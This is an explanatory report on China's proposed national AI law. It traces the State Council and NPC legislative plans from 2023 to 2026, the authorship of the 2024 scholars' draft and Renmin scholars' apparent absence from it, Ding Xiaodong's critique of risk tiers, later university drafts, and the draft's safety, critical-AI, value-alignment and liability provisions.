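# Renmin University's Future Rule of Law Institute and China's 2024 scholars' draft AI Law

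## China's planned AI law and its place on the official legislative plans

China has no single law on artificial intelligence. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* (2026), a lawyers' guide, explains that China governs the field through general statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and through ministry rules for particular technologies such as recommendation algorithms, generative AI and AI companions. The government has planned a general AI law since 2023 but has published no draft. Legal scholars have written complete drafts of their own.

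The two best-known drafts come from Beijing. A group led by Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law wrote the Artificial Intelligence Law (Draft for Suggestions from Scholars), the scholars' draft for short, which appeared on 16 March 2024. A separate group led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy, wrote the Model AI Law. Its first version dates from August 2023, and DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) presents it in English as an unofficial text. Neither draft has any legal standing. Renmin University of China has its own centre for law and technology, the Future Rule of Law Institute, but the published author list of the scholars' draft includes nobody from Renmin, so any claim that its scholars contributed needs other evidence.

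The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so English translators of these drafts have to pick one. The bilingual version of the legislature's five-year plan by NPC Observer (2023), a website that follows Chinese law-making, uses "safety" for the Hazardous Chemicals Safety Law but "security" for the Cybersecurity Law and the Law on Ensuring Food Security. The danger is mostly accidents for chemicals, attackers for networks and shortages for grain. In an AI law, a required *anquan* assessment could refer to model failure, misuse, data theft or threats to the state, depending on the context. A translation that uses "safety" throughout will make the Chinese text look closer to Western debates on AI safety than it may be.

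### How a bill reaches the legislature

China's legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), meets in full only once a year, and its Standing Committee passes most laws. A bill on a technical subject usually starts in a ministry. *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025), the circular containing the 2025 legislative plan of the State Council, China's cabinet, sets out the ministry's role. The ministry researches the subject and gathers opinions. If the text touches another department's duties, the ministry has to negotiate with that department, and if it creates permits or costs money, the ministry needs the consent of the offices in charge of those matters. The Ministry of Justice then examines the text. It can send back a defective draft, and it can organise the drafting itself for urgent projects that matter to the Party leadership. Once the State Council approves the bill, it goes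 to the Standing Committee, which normally reads a bill three times and publishes the draft for comment before voting.

China has no dedicated AI regulator. According to Legal 500, the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the market regulator and the police ministry each regulate part of the field. A general AI law would have to satisfy these departments and divide powers among them.

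The State Council and the Standing Committee each publish a legislative work plan every year. The State Council's plan lists the bills it intends to send to the Standing Committee that year, with the ministry responsible for each, and adds a looser list of bills it is preparing to send. The Standing Committee's plan sorts bills into those already before it, those due for a first reading, and preparatory projects. NPC Observer (2024) calls the preparatory projects "backup projects" and explains that most will probably become law eventually but are unlikely to come up that year.

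Bills on the legislative plans advance at very different speeds. The Telecommunications Law was listed as a backup project in NPC Observer's *China’s National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023) and is still a preparatory project in the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026). The Healthcare Security Law moved much faster. In 2025 it was on the State Council's main list but only among the preparatory projects in the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２５年度立法工作计划* (2025), and the 2026 plan lists it among the bills already under review. An entry on either body's plan is therefore decent evidence that officials want a bill, but it gives no date and none of the bill's wording, so it doesn't show whether the drafters have used a scholar's text.

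Scholars nonetheless have reason to write for this process. *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024), a notice from the law firm Akin, describes the scholars' draft as addressed to the public and the legislature. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２４年度立法工作计划* (2024) includes a general call for closer contact with think tanks, universities and the China Law Society so that lawmakers can use research, and its 2026 plan has a similar passage. No ministry has to use the scholars' draft, but a ministry can borrow more easily from numbered articles than from a journal paper, and a full text lets critics argue over exact wording before an official version exists.

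### The listings from 2023 to 2026

The State Council first listed an AI law on 6 June 2023. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced State Council Legislative Work Plan 2023* (2023) records the entry as the preparation of a draft Artificial Intelligence Law for submission to the Standing Committee, and Caixin Global (2023) reported it similarly. Some readers took the entry as a deadline. Feng (2023), in the South China Morning Post, expected a draft to be ready for lawmakers within the year, but none appeared. The State Council issued its next plan on 9 May 2024, with 21 bills to submit, according to Wininger's *China's State Council Releases 2024 Legislative Work Plan* (2024). Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, pointed out that the AI law was again only a preparatory project.

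The State Council's 2025 legislative plan no longer named an AI law. It listed 16 bills to submit and another 25 in preparation, and mentioned AI legislation only in one short sentence in the paragraph on science, education and culture: 推进人工智能健康发展立法工作, "advance legislative work on the healthy development of AI". The government marked the published text as abridged, so the law's absence from the full plan is not quite certain, though the numbered list of bills has no gap.

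The State Council's plan for 2026 is stronger in tone but still lists no bill on AI among the 14 to be submitted and 28 in preparation, according to the full translation of the lists in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). In the preface, the State Council now promises to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI, and separately to improve the rules on data, computing power, algorithms and key applications.

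"Legislation" (立法) is a broader term than "law" (法) because it also covers administrative regulations, which the State Council can issue on its own authority. In its 2025 plan, for example, the State Council promised to advance legislation on outbound investment in almost the same words it used for AI. A year later, outbound investment had become a named project with three drafting ministries, but the project was a State Council regulation, and no bill on the subject was listed for the legislature. The word "comprehensive" and the Standing Committee's own interest in AI make that outcome less likely for AI legislation.

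The Standing Committee did not list an AI law by name in any of the four years. None of the ten new laws that NPC Observer gives as backup projects for 2023 is an AI law. In September 2023 the Standing Committee released its plan for the five years to 2028, and none of the plan's 130 numbered projects is on AI. A closing passage lists AI among the fields in which the committee will schedule bills "at the appropriate time" where the Party leadership's decisions require them. The five-year plan is a non-binding guideline, as NPC Observer stresses.

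The NPC Standing Committee's annual plans have included AI since 2024, at the very end of the preparatory projects, after all the bills with titles. Under each plan, the parties concerned should press ahead with research and drafting on "the healthy development of artificial intelligence", and the committee will schedule a review as circumstances allow (视情安排审议). The same sentence also lists other subjects, such as the fiscal and tax system. Its item on the internet has changed each year, from internet governance to unlawful conduct online to online violence. The wording on AI has stayed the same, so the acceleration in the 2026 plans comes only from the State Council.

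The NPC's and the State Council's legislative plans are easy to confuse, especially since both plans for 2026 came out on 11 May, as Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) reported. Law-firm summaries often do not help. Akin's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) said that the State Council "will submit" the draft AI law for review in 2024, although the plan's entry was only preparatory. Legal 500 mentions the NPC's plans for 2025 and 2026 but not the State Council's, so its readers would not learn that the State Council had once listed a draft AI law and then stopped.

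### The dispute over a unified law

The vaguer wording of 2025 fits a speech given in Beijing in July 2024 by Wang Hongyu, who headed the research office of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission. According to Geopolitechs, which recorded the speech, Wang wanted to extend existing law through interpretation first, then let local governments or the State Council make rules for particular applications, and deal with urgent problems through short statutes or amendments. Wang said a general AI law should cover only the basic questions common to the whole field. Wang also warned against too much caution, saying that "not developing" is the greatest insecurity. The Chinese for "insecurity" is *bu anquan*, so under this slogan slow technical progress is itself a failure of *anquan*. Geopolitechs concluded that no AI law would pass for at least two or three years.

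The legislature has since done roughly what Wang described. In 2025 it amended the Cybersecurity Law and added an article under which the state supports AI innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and security supervision. Legal 500 notes that the article sets no detailed duties for companies.

In April 2026, two articles in state media argued against a unified AI law. According to Concordia AI's newsletter on AI safety in China, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), the articles said that the conditions "are not ripe" and that a systematic AI law is "not advisable" because it would be too rigid for a technology that changes so quickly.

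Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at CASS, gave a fuller version of the argument in a Legal Daily interview in July (Li 2026, *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议*). Zhi favours rules for separate fields first and a unified law later. Uses of AI differ so much between industries that Zhi thinks a law covering all of them would contain only empty principles, while court cases and local experiments are building up the experience needed for a good statute. In Zhi's view, a unified law should wait until lawmakers understand how the technology develops, how industry uses it and how the present rules are working. Zhi sets no threshold for any of these conditions, so it is hard to know what would satisfy them. Zhi and Zhou Hui both work at CASS, so the Model AI Law cannot be taken as the academy's position.

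Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026), published in October, is the nearest thing to a reply to the April articles, though it does not mention them. The state news weekly interviewed scholars and local officials about the AI statutes that Jiangsu, Guangdong, Hangzhou and other places are drafting. Zhang Linghan, the leader of the scholars' draft, welcomed these as exploratory steps towards national law. But the interviewees also held that some matters need national rules, including liability, citizens' rights and governance across regions. They want a national rule that AI has no legal personality and that people answer for what it does, with separate responsibilities for those who provide, deploy and use a system. The point about liability is sound, because Chinese law reserves the basic rules of civil liability for national statutes, so a city cannot set them. That does not mean everything else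 has to go into the same law, and an amendment to an existing statute might be enough.

The two objections to a unified law also conflict, because a detailed statute risks being rigid and a general one risks being empty. According to Concordia AI, scholars at Nanjing University took the general approach in April 2026 with a 13-page "basic law" that left the detail to later regulations. The two earlier drafts were about 30 pages each. The shorter draft answers the objection about rigidity but is open to Zhi's objection that a general law would be empty. In the same interview as Zhi, Dai Xin of Peking University proposes what looks like a middle course, a law that names the interests everyone in the industry must consider and then sets out who decides which questions and by what procedure. Such rules should go out of date slowly, and they would also have substance in a system with no dedicated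 AI regulator.

In 2026, officials promised to speed up work on an AI law. In its March work report, the Standing Committee promised more research on AI legislation, and Global Times (2026) quoted a committee member, Xu Anbiao, on the need to balance regulation with protection. Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等* (2026) reports that the vice-minister of justice, Wu Zeng, listed comprehensive AI legislation among the year's tasks at a government press conference. Wu also promised to speed up research and progress on the legislation, but gave no date for a bill.

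Two later statements came from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency. On 31 July, ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) ran under a headline that the NDRC would speed up the "Artificial Intelligence Law". The article quotes the spokesman Jiang Yi on risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response but doesn't mention a law, so it is weak evidence that the law named in the headline is back on the agenda.

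A firmer statement came on 3 November, when Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said that China would accelerate "foundational, comprehensive legislation" on AI (基础性综合性立法), as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports. "Foundational" goes beyond the wording of the May plan and suggests a statute on which other rules would be based. But Wang also promised faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and key applications, which is much of what opponents of a unified law want first. In the remarks Caixin printed, Wang gave no date and named no drafting ministry. Scholars at Zhejiang University had published another proposal in October, but the government had still not published a draft.

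## Who wrote the drafts, and what part Renmin scholars had

No Renmin scholar is among the seven people who wrote the scholars' draft. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the text in English as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, with the members of the drafting group and their posts:

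| Drafter | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Linghan | Professor | China University of Political Science and Law |
| Yang Jianjun | Professor | Northwest University of Political Science and Law |
| Cheng Ying | Senior engineer | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology |
| Zhao Jingwu | Associate professor | Beihang University |
| Han Xuzhi | Associate professor | East China University of Political Science and Law |
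| Zheng Zhifeng | Professor | Southwest University of Political Science and Law |
| Xu Xiaoben | Associate professor | Zhongnan University of Economics and Law |

Cheng works for a research institute under the industry ministry, one of the departments that would have to agree to an official bill. This is the group's closest tie to government, but Cheng's name on a scholars' proposal does not make it the ministry's position. In its introduction, CSET calls the text "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law", which could lead readers to think it is official.

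Only Akin suggests that more institutions were involved, saying in its notice that seven law schools drafted the text "with support from other universities". Akin does not name these universities or explain their support, so they may have commented on the draft in detail or only provided a meeting room. Its count of seven law schools is also imprecise, since Cheng's institute is not a law school. Global Times, which covered the launch on 16 March 2024, counted seven universities and research institutions, and quoted Zhang, Zhao, Cheng and Xu. Its report mentions no speaker, reviewer or supporter from Renmin. Renmin may be one of the universities Akin did not name, but Akin's notice gives no reason to single it out from other law schools in China.

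The institutes involved have similar names, so the draft could easily be credited to the wrong university. CSET took the Chinese text from the WeChat account of the Digital Rule of Law Institute (数字法治研究院) at East China University of Political Science and Law, Han's university. Renmin's centre is the Future Rule of Law Institute (未来法治研究院), and Zhejiang University has its own Digital Rule of Law Institute.

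Soon after the launch, six of the seven drafters (all but Xu) wrote *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("AI law: necessity and feasibility") with Zhou Hui, who led work on the Model AI Law, and Zhou Ruijue of Beihang (Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues, 2024). The two drafting groups were therefore in contact and willing to publish together. In their introduction to the article, the editors of Beihang's journal noted that most scholars now wanted faster legislation but still disagreed about its aims, structure and rules. No Renmin scholar took part, but the editors invited the contributors, so we can infer little from this about who commented on either draft.

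### The contributors to the Model AI Law

The evidence on the Model AI Law is less complete. DigiChina's translation of version 1.0 credits a CASS research group studying AI ethics review in China. The group grew much larger for version 2.0, which came out on 16 April 2024, a month after the scholars' draft. According to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024), the drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation. Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) lists CASS, the Internet Society of China, Tsinghua, Tongji, Shanghai Jiao Tong "and others" as hosts of the launch.

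Neither report names Renmin, but neither lists all 20 institutions. Renmin has one of the country's leading law schools, so it could plausibly be among them, but this is a guess. Even if its involvement were confirmed, that would not show which articles a Renmin scholar had worked on.

*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, issued in June 2025 by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, credits 30 people by name. The list does not include Ding Xiaodong, Zhang Jiyu or Guo Rui, three Renmin legal scholars who work on AI. The record gives no affiliations, so someone else on the list could have a Renmin link. Version 2.0 may have had different contributors, so the list doesn't establish who worked on it.

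*Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) analyses the Model AI Law alongside case studies of autonomous driving and financial AI. All five of the paper's authors share their names with people credited on version 3.0 of the proposal. Some of the names, such as Wang Wei, are common, but five matches on a paper about the same proposal are unlikely to be chance, so the paper is probably best read as an account by insiders rather than an outside view.

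### Ding Xiaodong's argument against uniform risk tiers

The Future Rule of Law Institute is also known in English as the Institute of Law and Technology. Guo Rui, a researcher there, works on AI ethics and has sat on the AI sub-committee of China's national committee for information technology standards. Scholars can also shape AI rules through technical standards, without helping to draft a bill. The institute's WeChat account, 人大未来法治研究院, has circulated an abstract on AI ethics, according to which "autonomy" sets AI apart from ordinary tools. AI is now deeply involved in human decisions, either because of how the technology works or because of the role society gives it.

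The institute's deputy director, Ding Xiaodong, is a professor at Renmin's law school and has written on what a Chinese AI law should do. Ding's *人工智能风险的法律规制* ("The legal regulation of AI risk", 2024) is mainly a critique of the European Union's AI Act. It appeared in 法律科学, the law journal of Northwest University of Political Science and Law.

Ding begins by noting that lawyers used to ask whether AI would replace people and now mostly ask what risks it creates. The EU sorts these risks by type, into product risks and risks to fundamental rights, and by level, into prohibited, high, limited and minimal, with special rules for generative AI and large models. Ding finds the division by type reasonable but sees a tension in it. This is understandable, since an engineer can test a machine for faults before sale, but whether a system violates somebody's rights depends on who uses it, on whom and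 for what decision. Ding is harsher about the levels, calling them "unscientific and rigid", and also has doubts about the rules for large models. Ding attributes all these problems to the attempt to regulate AI risk uniformly.

Ding's alternative is regulation by context (场景化规制). Authorities would supervise AI within each industry and through existing legal relationships, and the rules would apply to whoever uses the AI or to the finished product that contains it. If a hospital used a diagnostic model, for example, medical law would govern the hospital and the device, and the company that trained the model would have few general duties. Ding wants public rules for AI systems and their providers where national security or major public safety is at stake, and self-regulation elsewhere. Ding also distinguishes companies from public authorities, and argues that the law should handle market risks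 mainly through tort, where injured people sue for compensation after the harm.

The EU Act varies more with context than the word "uniform" suggests. Its high-risk class covers eight areas of application, as Cheng Ying told Global Times at the launch of the scholars' draft. Ding's complaint is stronger as an objection to applying one set of duties to all eight.

The reliance on tort law is harder to defend. Tort works reasonably well when victims notice the harm and can trace it, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that a model was involved. A fault in one foundation model can also spread to thousands of businesses, and fixing the model would then be cheaper than suing its users one by one. Ding's exception for major public safety would cover the worst of these cases. Depending on where that exception ends, the maker of a model that helps amateurs with cyberattacks could have binding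 duties before release or almost none.

### How Ding's views compare with the scholars' draft

Ding and the drafters both reject the EU's risk tiers. Cheng told Global Times that the EU had followed a traditional approach of "comprehensive and strict government regulation", while the Chinese draft concentrated on critical AI, which Article 50 defines. The draft also has a chapter on special applications, which to some extent regulates AI by context. It encourages liability insurance too, which fits a system that relies heavily on compensation after harm occurs.

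Zhang Linghan's own position is compatible with Ding's. In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (2024) ("What kind of AI law does China need?"), published in the same journal two issues before Ding's article, Zhang called for a law in the style of general provisions (总则式), aimed at promoting development, with rules to be refined gradually. Sector regulators could add the detail that Ding wants. Ding does not oppose an AI law as such, but advises on how China should legislate and objects to copying the EU.

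But the draft is more uniform than Ding would like. Article 9 tells developers and providers in general to assess and explain safety risks and to set up human supervision and audits. Under Article 35, people whose interests an AI product may significantly affect can demand an explanation from its provider, reject a fully automated decision and have it remade with human participation. Neither article makes Ding's distinction between companies and public authorities, and both put the duty on those who make or supply the AI, whereas Ding would mostly place it on those who use it.

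The two sides differ more clearly on copyright. Ding (2024) argues in *Deconstruction and Reconstruction of Copyright* that the rights in a model's output should depend on whether fair use covers training on copyrighted works. If it does, the output should belong to the public domain, and AI companies should be able to protect it only through unfair-competition law and a special, narrower right. If it does not, the companies should receive the economic rights of copyright in the output.

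Ding reaches this position by giving up the "romantic author", the idea that copyright rewards one person's creative spirit. Ding would treat copyright as a set of separate rights and grant each only where it serves a purpose. AI companies would initially hold the right to put their name to a work, which would give them an incentive to protect their reputation. For works that pose a high risk to the public, signing would become a legal duty.

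The scholars' draft covers both training data and AI output but doesn't connect them. Article 24 lets developers train on copyrighted data without permission or payment under certain conditions, so by Ding's reasoning the output should mostly be free to use. But Article 23 provides for rules to protect intellectual property in AI-generated content, and protects rights that people form by using AI in creative work. It includes the phrase "in accordance with law", so a later statute could still adopt the narrower right that Ding prefers. If Ding had shaped these two articles, they would probably be linked in some way.

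Even the points of agreement are poor evidence that Ding contributed to the draft. Doubts about the EU Act were common among Chinese scholars, and Ding's article on it came out after the draft did. The copyright abstract appeared on the institute's website on 12 March 2024, four days before the launch, but it proposes no wording for an AI law. The science ministry funded Ding's work on AI risk through a major project of 2022, so Ding may well have had a way to reach officials other than through a scholars' draft.

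### The drafts from Nanjing and Zhejiang

Scholars at two more universities published full proposals in 2026, and Renmin appears in neither. In *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, Concordia AI counted the Nanjing group as the third in China to release one, after CASS and China University of Political Science and Law, so it evidently knew of no Renmin draft in April 2026. Four bodies issued the next proposal, all based in Zhejiang, according to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026).

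Chen Kun, lead author of the Nanjing "basic law" of 9 April, had proposed it as one of four parallel statutes, with the others covering risk, innovation and AI in the public sector. The separate public-sector law resembles Ding's separation of state from market. But the draft also sorts AI by risk, with a list of prohibited uses and a broad high-risk class that includes education, employment, finance and healthcare. This approach is much closer to the EU model, which Ding rejects.

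Zhejiang University launched version 1.0 of its draft on 24 September. Red Star News' *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026) reports that the team cut the draft from 174 articles to 99 in about half a year, visited more than 20 companies and talked to the relevant ministries. The team also did research for two Hangzhou regulations, one on developing the AI industry and the other on making Hangzhou a "city of innovation and vitality". The team's leading theorist, Sun Xiaoxia, holds that risk comes from a mismatch between what a system can do, how reliable its judgement is and what task people give it. The draft grades capability and reliability on four levels each and the task on three. A system that can act for hours on its own but often misses abnormal inputs might be acceptable for sorting documents but not for tasks where lives depend on it.

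This answers part of Ding's objection to fixed tiers, because the same system can face different rules in different uses. But it requires much more assessment before any harm occurs, because the draft calls for a new judgement for each version, use and environment, and again whenever the system or task changes. Three grades of task and four each of ability and reliability make 48 combinations. Sun concedes that the team still has to work out how to test "cognitive maturity", how large a gap counts as a mismatch and how the results would fit with existing tort law. A regulator could not apply the scheme consistently without answers to the first two.

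Version 2.0 followed on 7 November with rules for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. 杨 (2026), in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*, reports that the draft separates three easily confused permissions: the user's instruction to the agent, the legal power to make contracts in the user's name, and access to another company's platform. Li Wenlong, one of the drafters, gives the example of ordering food. Asking an agent to compare two restaurants does not authorise it to buy anything. If the agent orders the wrong meal, the user does not automatically bear the cost, but the order is not automatically void. A platform that already lets its own agent place orders could not refuse another agent merely because it belongs to a rival, though it could set justified conditions on security or cost.

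When an agent causes loss, the draft divides liability among the companies involved according to their fault, control and contribution to the loss. The company that deals with the user must accept the complaint even if a supplier's model caused the error, and whoever holds the relevant records should normally answer a request for them within 15 working days. Access to those records would help with a weakness in Ding's reliance on tort law, because people can only sue over an AI system's mistake if they can find out what it did.

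## Safety duties and critical AI in the 2024 scholars' draft

The scholars' draft sets basic safety duties for everyone who develops or provides AI, and further duties for companies whose systems the authorities designate as critical AI. A separate article deals with general AI. CSET's translation (Zhang and colleagues) mostly renders *anquan* as "security" in the articles on basic duties and critical AI, but as "safety" in the one on general AI. This makes them look like different subjects in English, though the "security risk assessment" in Article 42 includes bias and ethics review. Yang Jianjun, one of the drafters, takes *anquan* to cover resistance to attack, reliability, transparency, fairness and privacy in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, the group's articles in Beihang's journal.

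### Duties on every developer and provider

Article 41 of the scholars' draft requires developers and providers to take technical and organisational measures against security incidents. They must check their software, hardware and deployment environments for weaknesses, monitor for attacks in real time and keep logs. The measures should match the size of the risk, its probability, the state of the technology and the cost. This is sensible for a small firm selling a spam filter. But if a harm is severe and unlikely, its low probability and the high cost of a safeguard both count against requiring the safeguard, and the article doesn't rank the four factors.

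Article 42 requires a company to carry out an assessment before it offers a product or service. The company must consider possible bias, the effect on the public interest and individual rights, security risks, whether an ethics review has taken place, and whether its protective measures are lawful, effective and proportionate. It can do the assessment itself or hire somebody else to do it. It must keep the assessment report for at least three years and repeat the assessment after any significant change.

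The company doesn't have to send the report to a regulator or wait for approval, and the article lists no result that would bar a release. A company that finds a serious problem therefore decides what to do under Article 41, by weighing the risk against the cost of dealing with it. An inspector or a court can later use the three-year record to see what the company knew.

Article 43 requires companies to deal with incidents immediately and report major ones "promptly". It doesn't define "major" or set a deadline in hours, and it leaves the reporting procedure to the State Council's departments. A provider that discovers unlawful use must warn the user, restrict the service or cut it off, and report the matter to the authorities (Article 46). Articles 47 and 48 add duties to prevent illegal content and to label AI output.

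Article 44 also lets an insurer inspect a customer's safety arrangements, recommend improvements, and raise the premium or end the contract if the customer neglects its duties. CSET's English translation refers to the safety of "insurance policyholders", but Yang's summary uses 保险标的 (the thing insured), so the duty is almost certainly to keep the AI system safe. An insurer has money at stake, so it might inspect a system more carefully than a company assessing itself would. But insurance is voluntary under Article 26, so a company can avoid a demanding insurer by not buying a policy.

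Under Article 49 of the scholars' draft, companies need a licence to enter the market only where another law or an administrative regulation requires one, whereas the Model AI Law would introduce its own permits. The draft sets stricter rules for some uses. Autonomous vehicles need licences for road tests and for sale (Article 75), and AI decisions can serve only as a reference in government decisions, court work and medicine (Articles 69, 70 and 72).

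According to the law firm Han Kun (2026), China already requires public generative AI services that can influence opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and then file or register. Article 53 of the scholars' draft preserves registration duties under other "laws and regulations". The generative AI rules are ministry rules, which rank lower, so it is unclear whether that phrase would cover them.

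### How a system becomes critical AI

Article 50 lists three types of critical AI and lets other laws add more. The first is AI used in critical information infrastructure. The second is AI with a significant impact on people's life, freedom or dignity. The third is any foundation model that has reached "a certain level" of compute, parameters and scale of use. Compute is the amount of calculation. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their number is a rough measure of its size.

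The draft gives no figures for these levels, and it is unclear whether a model must reach all three. CSET's translation has "and", while Concordia AI, in its newsletter AI Safety in China, paraphrased the article with "or" soon after the launch and called the criteria vague. The difference matters most for a powerful new model, which can have enormous compute behind it but no users yet. If all three measures must be high, such a model would become critical only after it had spread widely. Zhang Linghan's summary in the Beihang articles refers instead to foundation models at a certain level of *capability*, which would be a better test of danger than the measures in Article 50.

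The authorities identify critical AI and announce the results (Article 62). After that, a company has these duties:

| Article | Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | Plan, build and run security measures together with the system | Developers and providers |
| 52 | Set up a security body and name a responsible person, with public contact details | Developers and providers |
| 53 | Register on a national platform within 7 working days of the notice | Providers |
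| 54 | Assess the system at least once a year, fix problems and report to the authorities | Developers and providers |
| 55 | Monitor risks, disclose them to users and give users the means to supervise the system | Developers and providers |
| 56 | Keep an emergency plan, activate it in an incident and report | Developers and providers |
| 57 | Report mergers, divisions and closures | Developers and providers |

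The seven-day period starts from the notice, not from the product's launch. The authorities then have 30 working days to record the registration or ask for more material. Wang and colleagues see this sequence as a strength because companies can develop a system without barriers at the start and take on the heavier duties only once it is designated.

But the draft doesn't require a company to tell anyone that it has trained a very large model. Article 65 lets officials question companies and copy their records, but only if they already suspect there is something to find. Cheng Ying, another drafter, cites the American executive order of 2023 as an example of light regulation because it required disclosure only for models beyond GPT-4. That scheme at least began with a disclosure by the company. A similar reporting duty would place little burden on Chinese developers and would make Article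 50 much easier to apply.

Under Article 62, the authorities regularly assess designated critical AI systems or commission outside certification, carry out random inspections and tests, order audits where necessary and organise emergency drills. They may propose improvements after a random inspection. The draft gives them no express power to stop a system merely because it is dangerous. Article 82 allows them to suspend a business, but only for a serious violation. A regulator could probably find such a violation, because Article 7 requires companies to ensure that their products are safe and reliable.

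Under Article 56, the company itself "may" interrupt operation in an emergency and must resume promptly once the risk has gone. The article thus makes restarting mandatory but stopping optional. This is reasonable for a power grid, where an outage is itself dangerous, but less so for a foundation model that has begun helping people attack networks.

The draft also leaves unclear who would administer these provisions. Article 59 divides supervision among existing departments, each within its own field. A foundation model used by banks, hospitals and schools does not clearly fall under any one of them, so much would depend on the coordination mechanism in Article 58.

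### The drafters' case for a narrow regime

Zhang's main reason for the category of critical AI is economic. In the Beihang articles, Zhang describes China as a "leading chaser" in AI and repeats the slogan that not developing is the greatest insecurity. A special regime for a few systems lets the law reduce the burden on everyone else. Zhang also argues that nobody can foresee how AI will develop, and the abstract of *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* describes adapting to this uncertainty as a central task of the law. Article 61 therefore requires the authorities to grade AI by its importance and potential harm, and to adjust the grades as the technology and its uses change.

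This partly explains the missing thresholds. A fixed compute threshold might be out of date within a year or two, and a department can change a guideline much faster than the legislature can amend a statute. The draft could still have set a provisional figure and let the authorities revise it. As it stands, a developer can't tell from the text whether its model is likely to count as critical.

In Global Times, Cheng defended the narrow scope by contrasting it with the EU's four risk levels. The contrast is fair for prohibitions, since the scholars' draft has no list of banned systems, but less fair for the burden on ordinary companies. Cheng notes in a contribution to the Beihang articles that most duties in the EU Act apply only to high-risk AI. Article 42 of the scholars' draft requires an assessment for every product, so a company with a harmless application could have more duties under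 the Chinese text than under the EU Act.

The drafters also disagreed about what the law should contain. Yang argued for a ban on certain evaluations of people based on their faces or fingerprints, and for measures to prevent social scoring and the monitoring of emotions at work and in education. Article 76 instead allows AI in social credit scoring as long as it doesn't infringe people's equal access to public services or other rights. Article 74 allows biometric recognition for a specific and sufficiently necessary purpose. Cheng wanted simpler filing and fewer duties for small companies. The draft helps these companies with computing power and data but doesn't exempt them from assessment.

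### General AI and value alignment

Article 77 is the provision closest to Western debates on advanced AI. Developers of general AI must ensure that it is safe and trustworthy "through value alignment and other technical means". Value alignment usually means training a system to behave in line with human values and intentions. Developers must also make the system more transparent and explainable, regularly assess its safety based on its risks and capabilities, and report the results to the authorities.

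Article 77 appears in the chapter on special applications, after medical AI, self-driving cars and social credit. Whether or not a system is designated as critical AI, the article applies to its developers, who have the most control over how a model behaves. It requires assessments even if the company hasn't offered a product, which is the trigger for Article 42. Read on its own, Article 77 therefore also covers a model that nobody outside the company can use.

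How many systems the general AI provision covers depends on Article 94, which defines general AI as AI "with broad cognitive capabilities" usable in multiple fields. An ordinary chatbot arguably qualifies already, since it can draft a contract, correct computer code and explain a medical test. The definition doesn't compare AI with human intelligence, though AI Safety in China notes that Western definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly do.

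The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. CSET's English translation uses "AGI" in Article 77, although its translator says in a note that "general AI" is preferable because of the definition in Article 94. Someone who reads only Article 77 in English could easily assume that it concerns a future machine with human-level abilities.

A wide reading of the article would require the developer of a modest chatbot to align it and report regularly to the authorities, even though its model was far too small to be critical AI. That is hard to reconcile with the drafters' aim of sparing ordinary companies. A regulator might therefore rely on the word "broad" to apply the article only to the most capable models. The wording allows either reading.

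Enforcement would be difficult on either reading, because the draft doesn't define value alignment or set a test for it. A developer could claim compliance by pointing to some training against harmful answers. Article 64 provides for a national evaluation platform with a unified framework, datasets and standards, which could eventually supply a test. Until then, an inspector could check whether the developer had carried out and reported an assessment, but would struggle to judge whether the model was aligned.

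### Fines, damages and leniency

Under Article 82, the authorities first order the company to correct the violation, warn it and confiscate any illegal income. If the company refuses to comply, they can fine it up to RMB 1 million. In serious cases, the limit rises to RMB 50 million (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover. The 5% limit is higher for companies with turnover above RMB 1 billion, but the article doesn't specify which limit applies or whether foreign sales count.

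A company can also lose its business licence for serious violations. The managers responsible face fines of RMB 100,000 to 1 million and a possible ban from senior posts. For a very large company, this personal liability may be the stronger deterrent. Under Article 84, a state body receives an order to correct the violation and its officials face disciplinary measures, but the body itself is not fined.

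People who suffer harm can sue for damages. For ordinary AI, Article 85 makes a provider liable if it failed in its duties under the law. For critical AI, the burden of proof shifts to the provider, which is liable unless it proves that it was not at fault. A patient injured after a critical diagnostic system gives a wrong answer would not have to find a mistake in the provider's testing, but would still have to show that the system caused the injury, which is often harder.

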